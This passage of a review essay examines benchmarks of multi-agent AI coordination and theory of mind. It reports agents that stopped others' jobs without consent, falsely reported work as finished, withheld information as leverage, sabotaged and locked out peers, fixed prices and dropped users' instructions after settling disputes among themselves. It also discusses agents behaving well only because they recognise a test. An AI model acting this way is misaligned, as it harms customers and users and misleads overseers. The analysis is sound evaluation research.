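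By the counts for each type, o3-mini had about 1,240 discrepancies, slightly more than one per utterance. Just over half were unsupported beliefs, which nobody could confirm, and about a third were omissions, where the model missed something that had changed. Only 18 were false beliefs. In the first two conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 had 149 and 139 contradictions, compared with o3-mini's 30 and 27. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that the models were coherent when the task was simple, but erred systematically when they had to reason about space or make sense of hesitations and slips of the tongue.

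The contradictions are hard to interpret because Kowalyshyn and Scheutz define them as disagreements between the two teammates, whereas the other three types compare the record with the reference. People who trace a team's beliefs want to find real disagreements, so a score that deducts points for every contradiction could penalise a model for finding one. It would be safer to count a contradiction as an error only when the reference shows that the two people agreed.

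Some discrepancies were also unavoidable because the searcher saw things and never mentioned them, so the fair comparison for a model is people who had only the words. The models in this study were observers, so the results apply only to literal theory of mind. The method would also be useful for teams of agents. In a hidden-profile group, for instance, it could show which member was missing a fact and when the others should have noticed.

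### One agent for each person

People increasingly send their own agents into shared spaces, such as a codebase or a group food order. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests whether a group does better when one agent, the coordinator, serves everyone or when each person has a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios cover four environments, and 74 of them form the benchmark MAMUBench. All the users were simulated. Current models could handle each request on its own, so that a difference between the two arrangements would reflect coordination.

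The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the environments. The separate agents could send each other messages.

| Environment | What the users share | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | An overnight budget of AI tokens | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
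| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth environment, groups ordered food or booked trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The failures had different causes in each environment. With the research jobs, no agent took charge. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users outperformed the coordinator.

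In the merge queue, four users each wanted a fix merged before a deadline that not all of them could meet. Teams merged the more valuable fix first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random order and at least 97% for the coordinator. Once the researchers told Opus agents the right priorities, the agents did better than the coordinator had, with or without a lead. So the Opus agents could follow priorities they were given but had not worked them out together.

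The group orders failed largely because an agent checked out too early. The user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed episodes, but it had reached that agent's context in only 47% to 67% by the time the agent checked out. In this scaffold, messages wait until the agent's next turn. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them. It also honoured the request in 46% when the failed episodes were rerun unchanged, so the check accounts for 27 percentage points of the improvement and luck for the rest. Allowing only a lead to check out made almost no difference. An agent can't take account of a message it hasn't seen, however good its theory of mind, so much of this failure is due to the scaffold.

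The clinic is the most useful environment for separating causes because the researchers varied how information arrived. In half the scenarios, a patient gave every fact about their condition in one call. In the others, the facts came in two to five calls, sometimes from a relative, and different agents might receive them. GPT-5.6-sol teams scored 4 points below their coordinator when the facts arrived together (92.8% versus 96.8%) and 36 points below when the facts were split across calls (56.9% versus 92.6%). For this model, nearly all of the gap came from splitting up the information.

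Opus 5 teams, by contrast, trailed by 12 points when the facts were together and 14 when they were scattered, so divided information explains little of the gap. In 57% of the failed cases in the scattered scenarios, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact by its last action but still didn't book the patient in time. Often it found a slot on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messaging even seemed to hurt. On the episodes run both ways, Opus teams whose agents couldn't message each other succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams whose agents could, though the agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes.

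Three instructions raised the Opus teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Agents were instructed not to pass an urgent patient on to anything other than a same-day visit, to act on information that came through somebody else, and to make the booking before ending the call. Every set of instructions tested included the first, and for Opus 5 the choice of accompanying instructions hardly mattered. The first instruction concerns how much a routine appointment should count and doesn't mention other agents. Part of the gap therefore came from judgement about priorities, and the coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions.

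MAMUBench isolates coordination better than most work-like tests because it changes the arrangement of agents while keeping the model and the requests the same. But the coordinator can both see what everybody wants and decide for everybody. Giving separate agents all of the users' requests would show how much each advantage contributes. The group's score also doesn't reflect some conduct that users would mind. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's research jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per episode, and episodes where this happened usually scored higher.

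### Two programmers or one

CooperBench, by Khatua and colleagues, has a similar control. Pairs of agents adding two features to the same software succeeded about half as often as one agent adding both. The lone agent had twice as much programming to do as each partner, so if programming were the obstacle, the lone agent should have struggled more.

CooperBench's documentation attributes 42% of the failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' budget. Wrong expectations come closest to a failure of theory of mind. But the categories can overlap, because one agent's broken commitment easily leaves the other with a wrong expectation. The shares add up to 100%, so each failure was apparently counted in only one category.

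Later results suggest that the size of the gap depends a good deal on the scaffold and the model. In May, CooperBench (2026) reported these pass rates on about 650 tasks:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Two agents sharing code | 51% |
| One agent | 56% |
| Team with a lead, a shared task list and a scratchpad | 61% |
| The same team without the protocol | 62% |

Pairs still did worse than one agent, but only by about 5 points. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten even if pairs and single agents were equally good. The structured team beat the lone agent by 6 points, and removing its protocol did not reduce its score, so any benefit probably came from the other parts, such as the task list. The lone agent lacked this extra structure, so it would be useful to test one agent with its own task list and scratchpad.

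A team that scores higher may still not be worth the expense. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons. A lead agent created the helpers and gave each one part of the task, and no helper began with facts that the lead lacked, so the test is mostly about delegation.

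### Requirements scattered around a company

In ordinary software work, facts are seldom divided so neatly between two partners. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places a coding agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues and gives it one of 101 assignments, each based on a real software project. The agent starts with a short handover note. It has to find out what to build by asking colleagues and reading documents, resolve any contradictions, write the code and hand it over. An assignment counts as complete only if the code passes all its tests.

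*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* ("Coding agents fail at follow-up questions in a team"), a German trade article (Cornelißen, 2026), reports that the requirements for an assignment are spread over about six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files.

| Model | Tests of new behaviour passed | Assignments completed |
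|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the others | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of 101 assignments both when it had to ask others about the requirements and when it received them all in writing at the start. That score alone therefore doesn't show how badly agents work with colleagues. Having the full requirements did reduce the share of tests it failed, from about 37% to just over 21%, but more than half of the shortfall remained even though it no longer needed to ask anyone.

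Another reason the number of completed assignments is a poor measure of coordination is that it gives no credit for partial success. If an agent independently met each of an assignment's ten requirements 79% of the time, it would meet all ten in only 9.5% of assignments (0.79¹⁰). An all-or-nothing score stays low until the agent is reliable at everything, and with counts as small as 8, chance can easily hide a modest improvement. The share of tests passed is a better measure of what asking colleagues contributes.

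Records of Opus 5.5's runs show that it was good at working out who would know, as it sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible. But it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages in a typical run, and it learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

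Other failures had little to do with asking. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed because of errors in the code, even though the agent knew what was wanted. Opus 5.5 also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. These incorrect reports are partly a coordination failure, because a colleague who reads the handover will build on work that doesn't function.

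Both kinds of difficulty matter to an employer, but they need different remedies. A list of open questions might help an agent that forgets to follow up, but better teamwork won't help one that can't write 3,000 lines of working code.

### Workdays without a control

Some newer benchmarks test a whole job without separating its parts. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), an agent works a nine-hour day in one of 56 simulated companies, with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. The agent has routine duties and a project with parts that only colleagues can complete, and new events interrupt its work. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

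These scores fairly summarize how far an employer could leave an agent unsupervised in such a company, but they don't show why it fails. A model might forget a procedure, run out of time or never ask the right colleague, and each would count as a failed day. An evaluator could learn more by running the same day with the colleagues' parts already done, or with everything they know written in the handbook. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) partly does this for software. It keeps the official tests of SWE-bench, an established set of real programming problems, and divides the evidence and permissions among agents that act for different owners.

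Simulated colleagues are the other weak point. In SWE-CoWork, a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all of them. It has no deadline of its own and doesn't get annoyed by repeated questions. Real colleagues might answer less patiently, or they might notice that the agent had misunderstood and correct it unprompted, which would make its job easier. For comparison, *CoworkerBench* (2026) had professionals take the agent's role in its simulated organisation. If they struggle in the same places as the agents, the simulation may be at fault. Using real people as the colleagues would be slower and more expensive, but it would test more directly whether an agent that copes with artificial colleagues can work with human ones.

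## What does a coordination score leave out?

Even if a benchmark carefully isolates teamwork, its score doesn't show whether other tests would detect the same ability or the agent is only good at that benchmark. It also doesn't show what the agent will do with the ability when nobody has told it to cooperate, or when cooperating with other agents harms someone else.

### Would another test rank the agents the same way?

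A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intended. Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence for this. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability rank people or agents in much the same order. Discriminant validity means that a test doesn't merely measure some other quality. With language models, that other quality is most likely to be general capability, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything.

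That tendency is very strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also found a dominant factor in a large collection of results and concluded that it was probably a stand-in for model size. If such a factor accounts for 75% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, the benchmarks will correlate at 0.75 even if they have nothing else in common.

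Very few studies have correlated scores for theory of mind or goal inference with coordination scores across models, and those studies are small. One of them, *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), had 14 models play the card game Hanabi in teams of five. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down what it thought the hint meant. A language model then compared these statements to produce a first-order score for how well the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's reason, and a second-order score for how well the hinter's prediction matched that interpretation.

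The first-order score had a correlation of 0.76 with points in the game, and the second-order score 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's intent matters more for collaboration than predicting how the partner will interpret your own intent. With only 14 models, though, a difference this large between the two correlations would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Models with higher theory-of-mind scores also did not always earn more points. Llama-3.3-70B had a higher average score than QwQ-32B (75.8 versus 72.1) but earned only about a quarter as many points.

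The study reports no control for general capability, and 0.76 is about what two unrelated benchmarks might show. The standard correction is a partial correlation. If T is the theory-of-mind score, C the coordination score and G general capability, then

r(T,C given G) = [r(T,C) − r(T,G) × r(C,G)] / √{[1 − r(T,G)²] × [1 − r(C,G)²]}

Suppose T and C each correlate 0.87 with G, as a typical benchmark would if one factor accounted for 75% of its variance. Controlling for G then shrinks the correlation of 0.76 between T and C to about 0.04. If they each correlate only 0.6 with G, it shrinks to 0.63, and theory of mind would still look important. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth without measuring G. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a related question, whether theory of mind is a better predictor than general language ability of how well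 models understand implied meanings.

Yadav and colleagues looked for the opposite pattern in their information-sharing game. They found a correlation of only 0.16 between a model's general capability, as rated by users of a public leaderboard, and the number of tasks its team completed. They tested only eight models, which is too few for this to be good evidence of discriminant validity. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be as high as the one in Hanabi.

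A more direct approach is to raise a model's theory-of-mind scores and see whether it becomes a better partner. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, using two prompting methods and two kinds of training. The methods raised scores on existing tests, but none produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with exam questions, programming and editing. GPT-4o's accuracy on the exam questions was 83.2% without these methods and 83.4% with the best one.

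The results were better for counselling and emotional support, where some of the methods significantly improved GPT-4o's ratings. But the gains were small, and Gong and colleagues' study with 100 people suggests that users often wouldn't notice them. The models may have learned the format of the tests, or exam questions may require little theory of mind. Either way, a developer can't assume that an agent with a higher score on a story test will be more useful to work with.

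### Social perceptiveness in human groups

Psychologists still disagree about whether people who are good at inferring what others think make good teams, even though they have studied far more human groups than AI researchers have studied models. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues gave various tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which they called c, explained about 43% of the variance in performance across tasks and correlated only weakly with the members' individual intelligence.

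Groups scored higher on c when members took more equal turns in conversation and did better on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of judging what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) later pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for c. How a group worked together predicted c better than its members' individual skill did, which supports using process metrics.

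Other researchers are less convinced. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled eight samples and found that c correlated 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, so it explained about 7% of the variance. More than half of the groups came from studies that didn't control for individual intelligence. *High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between social perceptiveness and collective intelligence. The eyes test may partly explain the disagreement. As *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out, many people score close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

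Theory of mind tests for people often correlate only weakly with each other, too. In the Strange Stories test, people explain why characters say things that aren't literally true. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* reports an average correlation of just 0.089 between this test and the eyes test across 27 samples. Unreliable tests and near-perfect scores can hide a real relationship, but the two tests may measure different things. A model's score on false-belief tests may therefore be a poor guide to how well it infers goals.

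Psychologists have some grounds for trusting theory-of-mind tests in children because the scores correlate with other milestones in social development. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) observes that language models have no comparable milestones, which is another reason to treat their scores with caution.

### What a language-model judge sees

Many process metrics use a language model as a judge to read the record of a run and decide whether a message helped or an agent reasoned badly. The judge can give credit for a good plan that no reference trajectory contains, but evaluators need to check its decisions.

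The first thing to check is what information the judge has. A judge that reads the whole record has information that no single agent had. If the pantry cook puts out an onion just after the stove cook has filled the pot, the judge may call the onion a mistake, although the pantry cook couldn't see the pot. A judge that reads only the messages misses what the agents saw but never mentioned.

To compare its judge with people fairly, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three experts only the information its judge had. The comparison shows whether the judge makes the decisions that people would make from the same record. It can't reveal errors that come from the record, because the experts would make them too.

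Evaluators usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two language-model judges labelled 360 runs. They agreed 80% of the time about whether a team had reasoned wrongly from the available evidence, but κ was only 0.17. Those figures would result if each judge applied the label to 14 of every 100 runs, but only 4 runs received it from both. The judges mostly agreed about runs without the error, which were common. They agreed much better about how information moved through the team, such as the round in which an agent first shared something.

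People don't always agree with each other either. Sun and colleagues, who split puzzles between pairs of agents, asked four experts to check their judge's labels. On whether an agent had made up a fact, agreement (κ) was 0.40 among the experts and 0.71 between the judge and the experts' majority vote. A vote evens out differences in how strict each expert is, so it's easier to agree with than any one expert.

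Detailed instructions seem to help judges. *ClawTrack* (2026) scores agents turn by turn with a separate marking guide for each task, and κ was 0.85 between the judge and the experts' average and 0.87 among the experts. Agreement was slightly lower on whether an agent had checked its results thoroughly enough, which is more a matter of opinion. Judges therefore seem more trustworthy about concrete events than about the quality of reasoning, which a test of theory of mind most needs to measure.

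A word game shows how much a coordination score can depend on the judge. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list without communicating. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon chose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

| Who knows the partner's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
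|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither player | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions, but in the second condition most of the 14 models tested matched on it in only about 20% to 30% of games. A judge that read the models' reasoning found that in many failures, the models had correctly tracked what both players knew. If the judge was right, the models had literal theory of mind in those games but didn't use it.

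But Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and served as the judge, so its success as a player may partly reflect word associations it chose itself. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet formally compared its labels with people's, though they plan to. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In the third condition, a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the partner is a surgeon and sensibly choose "stitches".

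### Did the stated reason drive the action?

Judges often rely on an agent's written reasoning, but a model can write a plausible justification for a choice that had another cause. *LLM-Hanabi*, for instance, treats the hinter's stated reason as its true intent. Two copies of a model might write matching explanations of a hint even if neither explanation reflected much of how they chose their moves.

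Yadav and colleagues read 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting. o3 explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers conclude that o3 withheld information deliberately, but acknowledge that agents can rationalise their choices in notes. The absence of such comments is also weak evidence of good teamwork, since they appeared in only 0.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's notes and its teams completed the fewest tasks.

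A stronger test is to change the supposed reason and see whether behaviour changes. When agents earned a bonus worth 10% of a task for every piece of information they sent, the output of o3 teams nearly tripled, from 17% to about 49% of the ceiling. This fits the explanation that a lack of incentive kept o3 agents from sharing. But a prompt that spelled out the best policy, with no bonus, also raised output by 83%, so part of the problem may have been that the instruction to "cooperate" was too vague.

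### When agents have conflicting orders

The agents in that game were told to work for the group. Anthropic tested what its models do when their instructions conflict. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

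Anthropic sorted 120 four-hour runs per model by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, locking the others out. In others, all but one gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. Some runs ended in a truce, where every agent agreed to a resolution, and some never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

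The 98% measures the outcome, not how the agents reached it. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this before they agreed on a truce. An employer would probably want to know about the lockout even if the agents later apologised. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can be quicker to use force.

### When agents agree at someone else's expense

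In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods at prices of their choosing. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise its own profit. Suppose the wholesale price is $10, three sellers all charge $15, and 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Each seller makes 30 × $5 = $150. If one seller drops its price to $14, it gets every customer and makes 90 × $4 = $360. Competition should therefore push prices down towards $10, and keeping them at $15 takes coordination.

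Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic reports that after it removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. This tacit coordination would score very well on a coordination test.

Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because fully competitive sellers would also end up charging the same price, close to $10. A better measure is how far prices stay above the wholesale price. Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices without any agreement. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name. If similar choices kept prices high, customers would still pay too much, even without an agreement between sellers.

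Some people see better coordination as mostly good news, because it makes teams more useful and their conflicts easier to settle. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Agents that recognised that the others were acting on conflicting orders were able to stop fighting, and many of them cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide.

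The other view is that the same skill lets a group of agents serve itself or its owners against everyone else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that agents with better theory of mind may be more likely to behave in ways nobody specified once they operate on their own. Some of the truces illustrate the concern. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict by holding a contest to decide which programming language performed best, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users. In one group, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

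Both views can be right, since they concern different people. A truce serves the users if it sends the decision back to them, but it may not if the agents settle it among themselves, and a count of truces doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### What a test of disposition would have to add

Testing an agent's disposition requires giving it a real choice and observing what it does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute, because models from different developers can behave almost identically in competitive games and still differ in how much they cooperate.

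A test of whether an agent will collude shouldn't make the choice too obvious. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), which tests how models help with civic disputes, points out that an evaluator who only makes blatantly manipulative requests, and counts every refusal as safe, won't learn how a model behaves under subtler pressure. An agent might refuse to "fix prices with our competitors" but match their prices when its manager complains about falling margins. The evaluator also needs to know that the agent can collude, because an agent that can't follow its rivals' prices will look honest.

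Some of the tasks should require the agent not to cooperate with other agents. The figures below are invented.

| Agent | Shares stock figures with colleagues | Turns down a rival's offer to fix prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with everyone | 100% | 0% |
| Cooperates with nobody | 0% | 100% |
| Considers who is affected | 95% | 95% |

A benchmark with only the first kind of task would rank the first agent highest. To score the second kind, evaluators have to record what happens to people outside the team, such as the prices customers pay or whether users get what they asked for.

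Good behaviour is also easier to fake than ability. An agent can't fake solving a hard puzzle, but it can behave well because it recognises a test. Disposition tests therefore need to resemble ordinary work closely. They also need many runs, because a rare failure can do a lot of damage. If an agent behaves well in all 120 runs of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that sets a thousand prices a day would fail up to 25 times daily.
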